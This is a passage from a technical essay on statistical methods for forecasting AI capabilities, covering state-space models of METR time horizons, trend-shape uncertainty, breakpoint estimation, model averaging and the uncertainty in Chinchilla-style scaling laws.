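### A comparison with global warming

Climate researchers face the same problem of estimating a level, a rate and a change of rate from noisy measurements, but they have far more data. Bennedsen and Vera-Valdés (2026), in *The kinematics of global warming*, applied a state-space model to five global temperature records. Four of them start in 1880 and contain more than 1,700 monthly values each. The model has a third hidden state, acceleration $a$, which follows a random walk. With $\Delta$ for the time between measurements, the level moves according to

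$$x_n = x_{n-1} + g_{n-1}\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{n-1}\Delta^2 + \text{noise}$$

and the rate changes by $a_{n-1}\Delta$ plus noise. One number, the size of the random changes in acceleration, controls the noise in all three states. The measurement equation adds the effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and sunspots to the hidden temperature, plus noise that can persist from month to month. For the uncertainty bands, Bennedsen and Vera-Valdés used a bootstrap that re-estimates the model on every artificial series.

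The state-space model put current warming at about 1.40 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, and other methods and all five records gave similar figures. The estimated rate of warming depended much more on the method. The state-space model gave about 0.47 °C a decade, materially higher than a quadratic curve or two straight lines joined at a break. Both fit long periods with few coefficients, so they can average away a recent change.

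Acceleration was the hardest to estimate. Its value at the end of the record was positive in all five datasets, but its statistical significance varied by dataset and method. Average acceleration since 2015 was easier to measure because it depends only on the change in the warming rate between two dates. It was about 0.19 °C per decade per decade and significant in all five datasets.

AI forecasters should expect the same order of difficulty, with a few dozen measured systems instead of 1,700 months. They could also include known changes in testing, such as a new scaffold, in the measurement equation, following the treatment of El Niño. Bennedsen and Vera-Valdés checked their model by looking for patterns in the filter's prediction errors, and found some remaining dependence at a lag of two years. With only a dozen prediction errors, the same check would reveal only large flaws in the model.

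### Fitting the model to AI data

Irregular release dates are the easiest difficulty to handle. The forecaster multiplies the growth rate by the time since the last result and scales the noise variances to match. Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 by two and a half months, so a rate of 0.70 doublings a quarter implies 0.58 doublings between them. *Bayesian analysis of dynamic item response models in educational testing* (2013) treats gaps between pupils' tests in much this way, but caps how much of a gap counts towards expected growth. *BRIDGE* divides the calendar into two-month windows and keeps only the best AI system from each, which is simpler but discards the other results.

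Keeping only the best results also removes evidence about test error. Suppose true ability follows a random walk with steady growth and each test has an independent error. If one result is too high, the next observed step will tend to be too small. The variance of the observed steps and the covariance between neighbouring steps are

$$\operatorname{Var}(y_t - y_{t-1}) = q_x + 2R$$
$$\operatorname{Cov}(y_t - y_{t-1},\; y_{t+1} - y_t) = -R$$

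Forecasters can distinguish test error from real jumps in ability by looking for reversals in the scores, because a real jump is not followed by one. A series of record scores can never fall, so it hides many of these reversals.

Even with all the results, it is hard to separate $q_x$ from $R$ in a short series. With $q_x = 0.16$ and $R = 0.86$, the correlation between neighbouring steps is −0.46. An estimate of that correlation from eight steps has a standard error of around 0.35, so the estimate could easily be near zero.

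The forecaster can do better by supplying an error variance calculated outside the model. Soto-Vásquez, Motta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decomposing the Spectral Density Function of an ARMA Process*, a study of the flickering X-rays from a pair of stars. They took logarithms to make the data roughly normal, then gave the Kalman filter a measurement-error variance they had calculated separately. For time horizons, METR's published intervals could provide this variance.

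Even when $R$ is known, $q_x$ is hard to estimate if $R$ is large. A simple estimate of $q_x$ subtracts $2R$ from the variance of the observed steps. With eight steps and the figures above, that estimate has a standard error of about 1, six times the true value. If every test were as precise as METR's measurement of o3, the standard error would be about 0.25. More precise tests would therefore improve estimates of future noise as well as the current level.

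Errors shared by successive systems, such as those from unusually easy long tasks, are worse because they persist from one system to the next and the filter treats them as ability. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* examines a sample of published evidence in which 52 of 71 quantitative results come from METR's programme, so the results are far from 71 independent measurements.

#### Several tests and several developers

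A state-space model can combine several tests of one hidden ability by giving each test its own measurement equation:

$$y_{k,t} = c_k + b_k x_t + e_{k,t}$$

Here $c_k$ and $b_k$ convert ability to the scale of test $k$. When a system has no score on a test, the filter skips that update. The model can therefore handle what *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls a moving battery, in which new benchmarks replace saturated ones.

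Scores also need to be converted when a test is revised. Seven AI systems have horizons on both METR's original task set and its enlarged one. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* compares their horizons and finds that a gap of one doubling on the old scale corresponds to 1.21 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. A forecaster who used the old scale for early systems and the new scale for later ones could mistake part of this stretch in the scale for faster progress. Reliably detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 systems measured on both task sets.

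More tests make the estimate more precise, but they help less if their errors are correlated. In the worked update, a second test with an independent error of the same size would raise the weight on the combined result from 0.37 to 0.54. If the two errors had a correlation of 0.7, the weight would rise only to 0.41.

The error variance also differs between systems. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which estimates capability from many benchmarks, the median standard error falls from 0.187 for the least capable fifth of systems to 0.084 for the most capable fifth. Developers and leaderboards run more tests on frontier systems, contrary to the paper's original expectation that saturation would make the frontier the least precise part of the scale. METR's horizons show the opposite pattern, so a model that combined the two measures would need a separate $R$ for each result.

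Scores on two tests can also rise together over the years without measuring the same ability, so a shared upward trend could make almost any set of tests look like measures of one thing. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) removes the part of each benchmark's scores that release date predicts, then looks for a common factor in what remains. This is a sensible check before fitting a model with a single hidden level.

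Forecasters face a similar choice in how to model differences between companies. They can give each company its own hidden capability level and have all of them share a growth rate, or they can track one frontier and estimate how far each company lags behind it. Either way, a release that sets no record still provides evidence about the pace of progress. But each company adds unknowns to estimate, and METR's public data cover only 26 AI systems.

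#### Scores that are not normal

The filter assumes symmetric errors, but the interval for Opus 4.6 extends 1.2 doublings down and 2.5 up. In the worked update, the prediction was below the test result, so the shorter, lower side applies. Using that side gives an error variance of about 0.36 instead of 0.86, which raises the weight on the test result from 0.37 to 0.58 and the best estimate from 8.1 hours to 9.2.

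A better solution is to model the successes and failures directly. *Learning meets Assessment* (2018) gives a simple dynamic item response model in which ability follows a random walk. The ordinary Kalman filter is not exact for such data, and simulation methods are exact but slow. Buccheri and colleagues developed an approximation that was 150 to 800 times faster in their tests, with average squared errors less than 2.5% higher.

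Nguyen and Fithian use a beta-binomial distribution to account for the correlation between repeated attempts at a task. It lets the chance of success vary by task even after adjusting for difficulty. A filter that ignored this correlation would give the test too much weight.

### Dynamic models already applied to AI

Rating systems for games have for decades modeled ability as a hidden quantity that changes over time. In Glicko, a chess rating system, a player's strength follows a random walk between rating periods, so the variance of the rating grows by a constant each period, as *Rating of players by Laplace approximation and dynamic modeling* (2023) explains. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (2023) compares Glicko's steps to those of an extended Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear equations. Setting the rate of change to zero gives the Bradley–Terry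 model, which gives each player a fixed strength.

Researchers who rank AI systems by people's preferences mostly use the fixed version. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, explains that a language model with fixed weights does not improve between comparisons, so the order of the comparisons should not matter. *CoArena* (2026) also uses Bradley–Terry, for agents that operate computers. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) considers Glicko-2 as one of four rating systems, but a rating that drifts poorly describes a system that stays the same. The frontier does change over time as new systems replace old ones, but these rankings do not model that change.

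Kalman filters are more common where the AI system itself changes. *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (2026) tracks a system's hidden chance of solving each training prompt during reinforcement learning. The variance of each estimate grows at every step and shrinks when the system attempts that prompt, which helps in deciding which prompts to use next. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) uses a filter to estimate how far a deployed agent has degraded and how fast it is degrading.

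*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) shows how poorly data can determine a drift variance. It models a company's agent with a hidden level and no growth rate, and estimates how quickly an evaluation goes out of date. If the company stopped testing, the standard deviation of the agent's state would reach 0.18 units after four weeks and 0.30 after twelve. It would reach 0.20, the size of the largest change the company had seen after an update, in about five weeks, but across the 95% interval for the drift rate, the time ranges from one week to 21. A company that used only the central estimate could therefore test far too often or far too rarely.

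Published state-space models of the frontier itself are hard to find. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models ability as a random process in which improvements arrive at random times and AI progress speeds up further progress, but it is mainly a theoretical study of when runaway growth would occur. Epoch AI fits separate straight lines to reasoning and non-reasoning systems, which lets growth differ between the two groups but keeps each slope constant.

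*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study of how well AI systems do workplace tasks, comes closer to letting the trend vary. It compares one trend for the whole period with a separate fit for each quarter and finds consistent patterns, although the quarterly fits are less precise. The paper favours measuring progress by the change in success rates, because a doubling time also depends on the slope of the success curve. If that curve is almost flat, a tiny improvement in success can look like an extremely short doubling time. A state-space model of the same data would fall between the two fits, since each quarter's estimate would draw on neighbouring quarters, with $q_g$ setting how strongly.

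## When the shape of the trend is unknown

The forecasts so far have assumed a shape for the trend, usually a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and allowed only for error in its coefficients. Their intervals have the stated coverage if growth stays steady, but they don't account for the possibility that growth will speed up or level off.

Uncertainty about the shape is closely related to uncertainty about coefficients. A straight line is the quadratic curve

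$$y = a + bt + ct^2$$

with $c$ set to exactly zero, so a forecaster who fits a line is making a plug-in forecast for $c$. Suppose the forecaster knows the current level and growth rate exactly, but could only estimate $c$ with a standard error of 0.2 doublings per year squared. This adds a standard deviation of 0.2 doublings to the forecast after one year, 0.8 after two and 3.2 after four, or a factor of nine in the time horizon. Adding $c$ to the model does not solve the whole problem, because a quadratic cannot represent a plateau or a sudden change of pace.

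### Four shapes fitted to the same results

Moss fitted his joint model of METR's results with four trends in ability. The linear trend has a constant doubling time, and the quadratic has one that keeps shrinking. The power law can curve up or down, and the saturating trend is an S-curve with a ceiling. The table gives the mean date at which three of them reach a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% credible intervals. Moss took the 125-year figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and used it as the horizon of an AI system that could automate coding.

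| Trend in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |

The saturating trend almost never reaches either threshold. All four fit the existing data about equally well.

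The quadratic trend's mean date for reaching a 125-year horizon is 18 months before the linear trend's interval begins. The mean dates differ less across trend shapes for shorter horizons, and are within ten months of each other for a one-month horizon. At 2,000 working hours a year, a 125-year horizon is more than 15 doublings beyond Claude Opus 4.5's, while Opus 4.5's is only six or seven doublings beyond GPT-4's.

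Kwa replied that METR's record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that most of these shapes would fit the early years badly. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss refitted all four to the longer record and found their scores even closer together. He also saw a kink around 2024 that no single smooth curve followed well.

### Why a leave-one-out score cannot choose between them

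Moss compared the shapes by their expected log predictive density under leave-one-out cross-validation,

$$\text{elpd}_{\text{loo}} = \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid y_{-i})$$

where $y_i$ is one observed result and $y_{-i}$ stands for all the others. The model predicts each result without having seen it, so a flexible curve gets no credit for fitting noise. The four scores differ by at most about 6 points on the enlarged task set and 3 on the longer record, in totals that cover thousands of attempts.

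The score tests prediction within the range of the data well, but the trend has little influence on it. If the missing observation is one system's result on one task, the system's other results already show how able it is. Suppose two shapes disagree by 0.2 doublings about a past system. If the system's own results get half the weight in estimating its ability, the disagreement shrinks to 0.1 doublings. For a system like Opus 4.6, that changes the chance of success on a task near its horizon by one percentage point. Over 500 such attempts, the better shape's score would improve by about 0.1 points.

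Leaving out all of a system's results would make the trend matter more. But the data would still include older and newer systems, so the test would measure interpolation, while forecasting requires extrapolation.

Epoch AI used a more relevant test in April 2026. It fitted eight trend shapes to the data up to a given date, scored their predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward by one observation and repeated this. It ran the test on its own index, METR's horizons, an index of mathematics tests and WeirdML, a machine-learning test that allows five submissions and no outside tools.

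On the first three measures, two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning systems (those trained to work through a problem before answering) and one for the rest. The reasoning systems started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best, but there was only about a year of data from before reasoning systems, so the test had little power to detect a change. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on the first three measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. The test also covers only six months ahead, and curves that agree over six months can be years apart on a 125-year horizon.

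### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that the data support a plateau about as well as exponential growth. METR had fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, with an inflection point far in the future. The inflection point is where growth in hours stops speeding up. Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting systems and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. They wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile and did not offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

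Their curve is

$$h(d) = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)$$

where $d$ is the release date and $\gamma$ is the ceiling. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which corresponds to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison is unfair. The sigmoid has an extra coefficient, and they fitted it to minimise squared error in the horizon itself, while METR fitted its line to logarithms.

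The choice of scale matters a lot. With errors measured in minutes, being off by half adds 4 to the sum of squares for GPT-4 (4 minutes) but more than 6,500 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (162 minutes), the newest system in the data. The good fit therefore depends mostly on a few systems from 2025.

They also fitted a model with a cause behind the curve, in which overall capability is the product of two technologies:

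$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

Here $b$ is the quality of the base system and $r$ is the quality of its reasoning, which is zero for systems without it. If both are modeled as sigmoids, the inflection points fall in November 2024 for $b$ and June 2026 for $r$. On this account, reasoning became the main source of growth just as base systems stalled, and growth will end unless there is another breakthrough.

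Ge and colleagues support this with a theorem about a product of evenly spaced sigmoids. The product grows exponentially, slows as each component passes its inflection point, and finally flattens. On a logarithmic chart, however, a sigmoid's slope can only fall, so a product of sigmoids can never accelerate. This conflicts with METR's estimated doubling times, which have become shorter. The fitted model avoids the conflict because it includes reasoning as one plus a sigmoid, which accelerates at first.

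The simple sigmoid has not fit later results. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists METR's time horizon estimates as 91 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 110 minutes for Grok 4 in July. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so an inflection between those dates implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes. Opus 4.5, released five days after the newest system in the data, was measured at about 300 minutes on the same task set. The standard error is 0.90 doublings, so that excess could have been chance. On the enlarged task set, where GPT-5's horizon is 55% longer, the ceiling would be around five hours, but Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of 4 hours, which implies a 50% horizon of 16 hours even if its success curve has a fairly steep slope of 1.

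The two-part model is harder to reject, because its forecast stayed close to METR's trend until July 2026. Results since then show no plateau. Kinniment and colleagues found rapid improvement in November, and GPT-6 Astra scores 16 points higher than GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Five months is a short test, though, and METR's old tasks can no longer measure the best systems' time horizons. The main evidence of slow growth comes from Naam, whose figures for real work at OpenAI cover only June to October.

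### How to estimate a breakpoint

Growth might also have changed pace on a particular date. The usual model for this joins two straight lines at a breakpoint $\tau$:

$$y = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\; t-\tau)$$

The slope is $b$ before the break and $b + c$ after it. For any fixed break date $\tau$, least squares gives the other coefficients, so the analyst tries many dates and keeps the one with the smallest squared error. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates on data from 17 record-setting systems released between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit puts the break at 8 April 2024, with growth rising from 8.3 to 15.5 index points a year, a ratio of 1.85.

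Two lines that meet at a break date always fit the data at least as well as one line. Epoch AI therefore compared the two fits with the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra coefficients, and found that it favoured the break by 13.5 to 1. But the criterion counts the break date as one ordinary coefficient, and searching over many dates gives more chances to fit noise than that penalty accounts for. If a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, running it on ten independent dates gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so searching 5,000 dates amounts to far fewer independent tests, but the false-alarm rate is still above 5%.

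Searching for the break date also affects the interval for the growth ratio. An analyst who finds the best date and then treats it as known ignores the uncertainty about the date. The analyst also tends to overestimate the change, because the search is more likely to pick dates where noise exaggerates the bend. Epoch AI avoided the first problem by resampling its data and repeating the whole search each time. The 90% interval for the ratio was 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. However, Epoch AI only compared one line with two, and did not test a smooth acceleration, which could produce much the same data without any break.

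A break in the trend is hardest to estimate when it is close to the end of the data. Suppose growth is steady at 15 points a year and the newest system, by chance, scores 3 points above the trend. If the analyst puts the break a year before that system, the estimated late slope is 18 points a year, or 1.2 times the earlier slope. If the analyst puts it two months before, the estimate is 33 points a year, or 2.2 times the earlier slope.

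Anthropic met this problem in April 2026, in its system card (a safety and capability report) for Claude Mythos Preview. It tried placing the break at each of the three previous systems and found that growth was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast after the break as before it. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives the slopes behind those two figures. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6, only two months before Mythos Preview. Anthropic also refitted its index as of each past release, to check whether every new system had looked like a break when it appeared. It concluded that the trend had bent upwards but said it did not know whether the faster growth would continue with later systems.

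*Over eight months of progress in two* points out that Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, was back on the old trend. The article also calculates that horizons would reach 11,136 hours by the end of 2026 if they doubled every month from then on, though it calls such doubling unlikely. Estimates for the best public systems in late 2026, converted from index scores, are mostly between 20 and 60 hours.

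### The acceleration at Anthropic

The evidence for a recent change of pace became much stronger in November 2026, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After an eleven-week investigation, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). If points on this index correspond to doublings as they do on Epoch AI's, the doubling time has roughly halved.

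Results from public systems alone are also consistent with the explanation in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that there was a single step up at Mythos and growth otherwise continued at its old rate. The two explanations give very different forecasts. If the horizon doubles every five points, the old rate of 15.5 points a year would bring 3.1 doublings in the next year. Growth at 1.9 times that rate would bring 5.9, making the horizon seven times as long as it would be at the old rate.

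Anthropic had published an estimate of about 1.7, and including the recent unreleased systems that METR saw raised it to 1.9. Those systems also added data after the break, and Mowshowitz argues that a single step no longer fits.

A step combined with faster growth still fits the data. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* with a jump at Mythos and found the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new slope ten weeks after the first Mythos system, to give researchers time to benefit from it, raised the ratio to 1.69. Both figures lie inside METR's interval. dprkay thought the growth rate had probably doubled only recently and had been closer to 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026, but warned that the error bars were wide enough for the bend to be noise.

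Unreleased systems can bias a trend if they appear only at the end of the series. Suppose progress is constant and a company releases each system three months after training ends. If a chart dates public systems by release and internal ones by the end of training, the internal ones appear three months too early relative to the public ones, which makes growth over the following year look 25% faster. The actual bias is probably smaller. According to dprkay, two of the internal systems share dates with public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

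METR based its wider range of 1.3 to 3 times on more than the index, but outsiders cannot check most of its reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two further caveats from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate any ratio that uses that period as its baseline.

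An industry-wide trend can steepen without any company speeding up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined revenue grew faster as Anthropic's share increased. Similarly, the industry's capability record would rise faster if a faster-improving developer took the lead from a slower one. METR's result avoids this problem because it concerns one company.

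The choice of scale affects the acceleration as well as the plateau. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder as they lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, the range that the best horizons passed through in 2023 and 2024. Ability therefore grew more slowly in those years than the chart in hours suggests, so the later acceleration would be larger if measured in ability.

### Averaging over shapes

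A forecaster who cannot choose a shape can treat it as one more unknown. If $M_k$ is a shape and $w_k$ is its weight, the predictive distribution is

$$p(\tilde y \mid y) = \sum_k w_k\, p(\tilde y \mid y, M_k)$$

In a simulation, the forecaster picks a shape at random according to the weights, then takes a posterior draw from the model with that shape. If the shapes have central forecasts $\mu_k$ and variances $\sigma_k^2$, and $\bar\mu$ is the weighted mean of the central forecasts, the total variance is

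$$\sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k^2 + \sum_k w_k\,(\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2$$

The second sum comes from differences between the shapes' predictions, and it can make the mixture wider than any of its components. Suppose a steady trend predicts 3 doublings over the next year and an accelerating trend predicts 5, each with a standard deviation of 0.8. The table shows the mixture for different weights.

| Weight on the accelerating trend | Mean (doublings) | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 6 doublings |
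|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 0.80 | 0.01% |
| 20% | 3.4 | 1.13 | 2.1% |
| 50% | 4.0 | 1.28 | 5.3% |
| 100% | 5.0 | 0.80 | 10.6% |

With equal weights, the distribution has two humps, and its mean of 4 lies in the dip between them. A forecaster should therefore publish the separate forecasts along with the average.

Mixing trends also widens the range of Moss's dates. An equal mixture of his linear and quadratic trends would put a 125-year horizon roughly between autumn 2028 and mid-2033, an interval of nearly five years, compared with 2.3 years for the linear trend alone and 3.7 for the quadratic. The saturating trend almost never reaches the threshold, so giving it a weight of even 5% leaves the 95% interval with no upper end.

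Bayesian model averaging, one of two standard ways to get weights from data, multiplies each shape's prior probability by its marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior for that shape's coefficients. This makes the weights sensitive to priors that hardly affect each shape's own forecasts. If the prior for the curvature $c$ is already much wider than the data require, making it ten times wider divides the quadratic's weight relative to the line's by about ten, although the fitted curve barely changes.

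Stacking instead weights the shapes so that their mixture gets the best leave-one-out score. It does not assume that any of the shapes is true, and it can combine two that are wrong in different ways. But when several shapes predict past AI results equally well, very different weights get almost the same score, so the score is a weak guide to choosing between them. Weights based on forecasts of later data, as in Epoch AI's test, would be more relevant but would rest on only a few separate six-month periods.

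### Are the weights just guesses?

For forecasts several years ahead, the weights are largely opinion. In his own worked example, Moss simply assumed equal weights for the quadratic and the power law and zero weight for the other two shapes. Someone could object that averaging makes such opinions look more precise than they are.

But a forecaster who uses a single shape has also chosen weights, 100% for that shape and zero for the rest. In the table, raising the weight on acceleration from 20% to 50% multiplies the chance of passing 6 doublings by 2.5, while raising it from zero to 20% multiplies that chance by more than 200.

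A mixture also limits how much a poor guess at the weights can hurt the forecast's score. It gives every outcome at least $w_k$ times the probability that shape $k$ gives it. If a shape with a weight of 20% is right, the mixture's log score is at most $\ln 5$, or about 1.6, worse than the score from using that shape alone. If the right shape has a weight of zero, there is no such limit.

This does not justify adding every imaginable curve to the mixture. Weight on a bad shape moves the median and widens the interval for no benefit. A forecaster who gave the simple sigmoid a third of the weight in early 2026 would have lost accuracy within weeks. The guarantee also covers only the shapes on the list, so a mixture of smooth curves still leaves out a sudden break after the last data point.

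Arguments about causes can help with such breaks, but they can also be wrong. *METR Time Horizons*, which predicted a slowdown, also expected that AI would not double the pace of companies' research until horizons reached about six months. At the current rate, that would have been in early 2028. METR found that by October 2026, when the best public systems had horizons of perhaps a few dozen hours, progress at Anthropic was already close to twice as fast, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

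New results can correct the weights, but measurement error slows this down. In the example with equal weights, suppose horizons grow by 5 doublings over the year. If the forecaster could measure this without error, the weight on the steady trend would fall from 50% to 4%. With a test error of 0.93 doublings, as for Opus 4.6, the same result would only lower it to 21%.

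## Predicting the capabilities of a planned training run

Before a training run starts, the developer has planned its computation, data and training method. Extrapolating a trend by release date uses almost none of this information. The developer can instead train a series of much smaller networks in the same way, measure their performance, and extrapolate to the amount of computation planned for the full run. This forecast doesn't depend on the pace of the industry's spending, because it extrapolates by computation instead of release date, but the other sources of error remain.

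### The scaling law for loss

The quantity that small runs predict best is loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. Lower is better. The most widely used formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who published it in 2022 along with a language model called Chinchilla:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

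Here $N$ is the number of weights in the network and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is a floor that no amount of size or data removes, and the other two terms are the extra loss from a finite network and finite data. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget the developer has to trade size against data. If the developer always makes the best trade, the law reduces to

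$$L(C) = E + K\,C^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

where $C$ is computation.

### An interval that was fifty times too narrow

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 networks. From the formula they estimated that the best number of weights grows with training compute $C$ as $C^a$, with a confidence interval for $a$ of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that this interval was far too narrow. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so such a narrow interval would have needed about 600,000 runs.

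*Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* recovered 240 runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, without access to the original data. Its refit gave $a$ a standard error of 0.018, which makes an 80% interval about 50 times as wide as the original. The originally published coefficients fitted the recovered data poorly and implied a best ratio of about 70 training tokens per weight. Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, in line with the original paper's two other methods.

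The cause was that the code averaged the errors over all runs instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the optimiser stopped too early. It also stopped early in the bootstrap refits, so the coefficients hardly moved from their starting values and looked more precise than they were. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirms from the chart that the interval was too narrow, and reproduces the narrow interval by starting every refit from the original solution, a common shortcut.

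The refit raised the floor $E$ from 1.69 to 1.82 and the data exponent $\beta$ from 0.285 to 0.366. It moved $a$ to 0.51 and the best ratio to around 20 tokens per weight. The main recommendation is still to increase size and data at about the same rate. But the refit has a wider interval, which matters for large runs. At $10^{26}$ operations, it is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per weight, which ranges from a network of 2 trillion weights trained on 8 trillion tokens to one of 650 billion weights trained on 26 trillion.

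With the refit's central values, the predicted losses of those two plans differ by only about 0.001, so a developer can be fairly sure of the result even when very unsure how to divide the budget. The floor is a bigger problem for the forecast because its standard error is 0.03, and the predicted loss at $10^{26}$ operations is only about 0.06 above it.

### How errors in the coefficients spread

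The coefficients are much less certain individually than jointly. In the refit, the standard error of $B$ is 62% of its value, but increasing $B$ and $\beta$ together gives almost the same loss at the sizes tested. A forecaster who drew $B$ and $\beta$ independently would conclude that the data term at 100 billion tokens is uncertain by about 80%, even though 100 billion tokens is well inside the range of the data. As with level and growth rate, the forecaster has to keep the values from each posterior draw together.

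The errors no longer cancel outside the tested range. Suppose a developer's pilot runs span a hundredfold range of computation. Curve A has the refit's floor of 1.82 and exponent $\gamma$ of 0.178, and curve B has a floor of 1.72 and an exponent of 0.156.

| Computation relative to the largest pilot | Loss, curve A | Loss, curve B | Extra computation curve A needs to match curve B |
|---|---|---|---|
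| 0.01 | 2.932 | 2.932 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.558 | 2.566 | – |
| 1 | 2.310 | 2.310 | none |
| 10 | 2.145 | 2.132 | 27% |
| 100 | 2.036 | 2.007 | 123% |

Within the range of the pilot runs, the curves differ in loss by at most about 0.008, no more than repeated small runs differ from each other. A hundredfold beyond that range, they differ in loss by only 0.03, but their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differ by a factor of 2.2.

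*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that if the loss floor were known, the error would grow with the logarithm of the extrapolation distance. An error of 0.01 in $\gamma$ changes the loss above the floor by 2.3% after a tenfold extrapolation and by 4.7% after a hundredfold one. Estimating the floor adds an error correlated with the errors in the other coefficients, as in the table.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, used four real series of training runs to measure how much curves that fit the same runs can differ in their predictions. They fitted the five-coefficient law in the usual way, starting an optimiser from each of 3,125 grid points and keeping the best result. Then they searched for other coefficients that fitted at least as well and compared the predictions at 300 times the largest run. The most extreme curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending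 on the series, in the predicted computation needed to reach the same loss.

Part of that range comes from poor optimisation, since the usual method missed the best possible fit by 2 to 180%. But on synthetic data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that disagreed by a factor of 75, even though they proved that both were within 1% of the best possible fit. Their ranges show the extremes but not how probable each curve is, so they are not prediction intervals. The ranges also leave out the scatter between runs, because the calculation takes each measured loss as exact.

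### Forecasts of loss tested on large runs

Actual forecasts have done much better than these extremes. Marin, an open project that publishes its training runs, registered a forecast of the final loss before training a network of 25 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page for one of the smaller networks in the same series, the forecast used 1/300 of the run's computation and came within 0.2% of the actual loss.

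Forecast accuracy depended heavily on the method. *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) compared predictions for the seven largest runs in this series. Marin's own forecast had an average error of 0.018, while the Chinchilla formula fitted to 81 smaller runs had an average error of 0.149. Adding corrections from TabPFN, a general-purpose network for predicting entries in tables, reduced the formula's average error to 0.009, although the error for the largest run was 0.032. *Skaling* (2026) reports a similar effect from changing the formula alone. On 112 expensive runs left out of the fit, a law that links the effects of size and data had an average error of 0.6%, about a quarter of the Chinchilla formula's.

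A forecaster who reports only the error in a scaling law's coefficients leaves out the uncertainty about whether its formula is right. Most published scaling laws include neither kind of uncertainty. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticises earlier work for giving only point estimates, which are risky to rely on when deciding whether to spend more on training. It instead trains a neural network on many artificial curves drawn from a prior. Given a few real points, the network returns a predictive distribution for the rest of the curve. In tests on real scaling data, its uncertainty estimates were better than those from standard posterior sampling.

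Li and Liu used TabPFN in the same way to forecast the ongoing training run of Marin's mixture-of-experts network, which has 535 billion weights, about 23 billion of them active for any one token. On 25 August 2026 they froze a forecast based on four smaller runs and the first 3.8% of the large one. Over the next 14 checkpoints its average error was 0.022, compared with 0.058 for Marin's official law, which had no interval. The official law fixes the floor at 1.5 instead of estimating it, although this coefficient causes much of the disagreement in long extrapolations.

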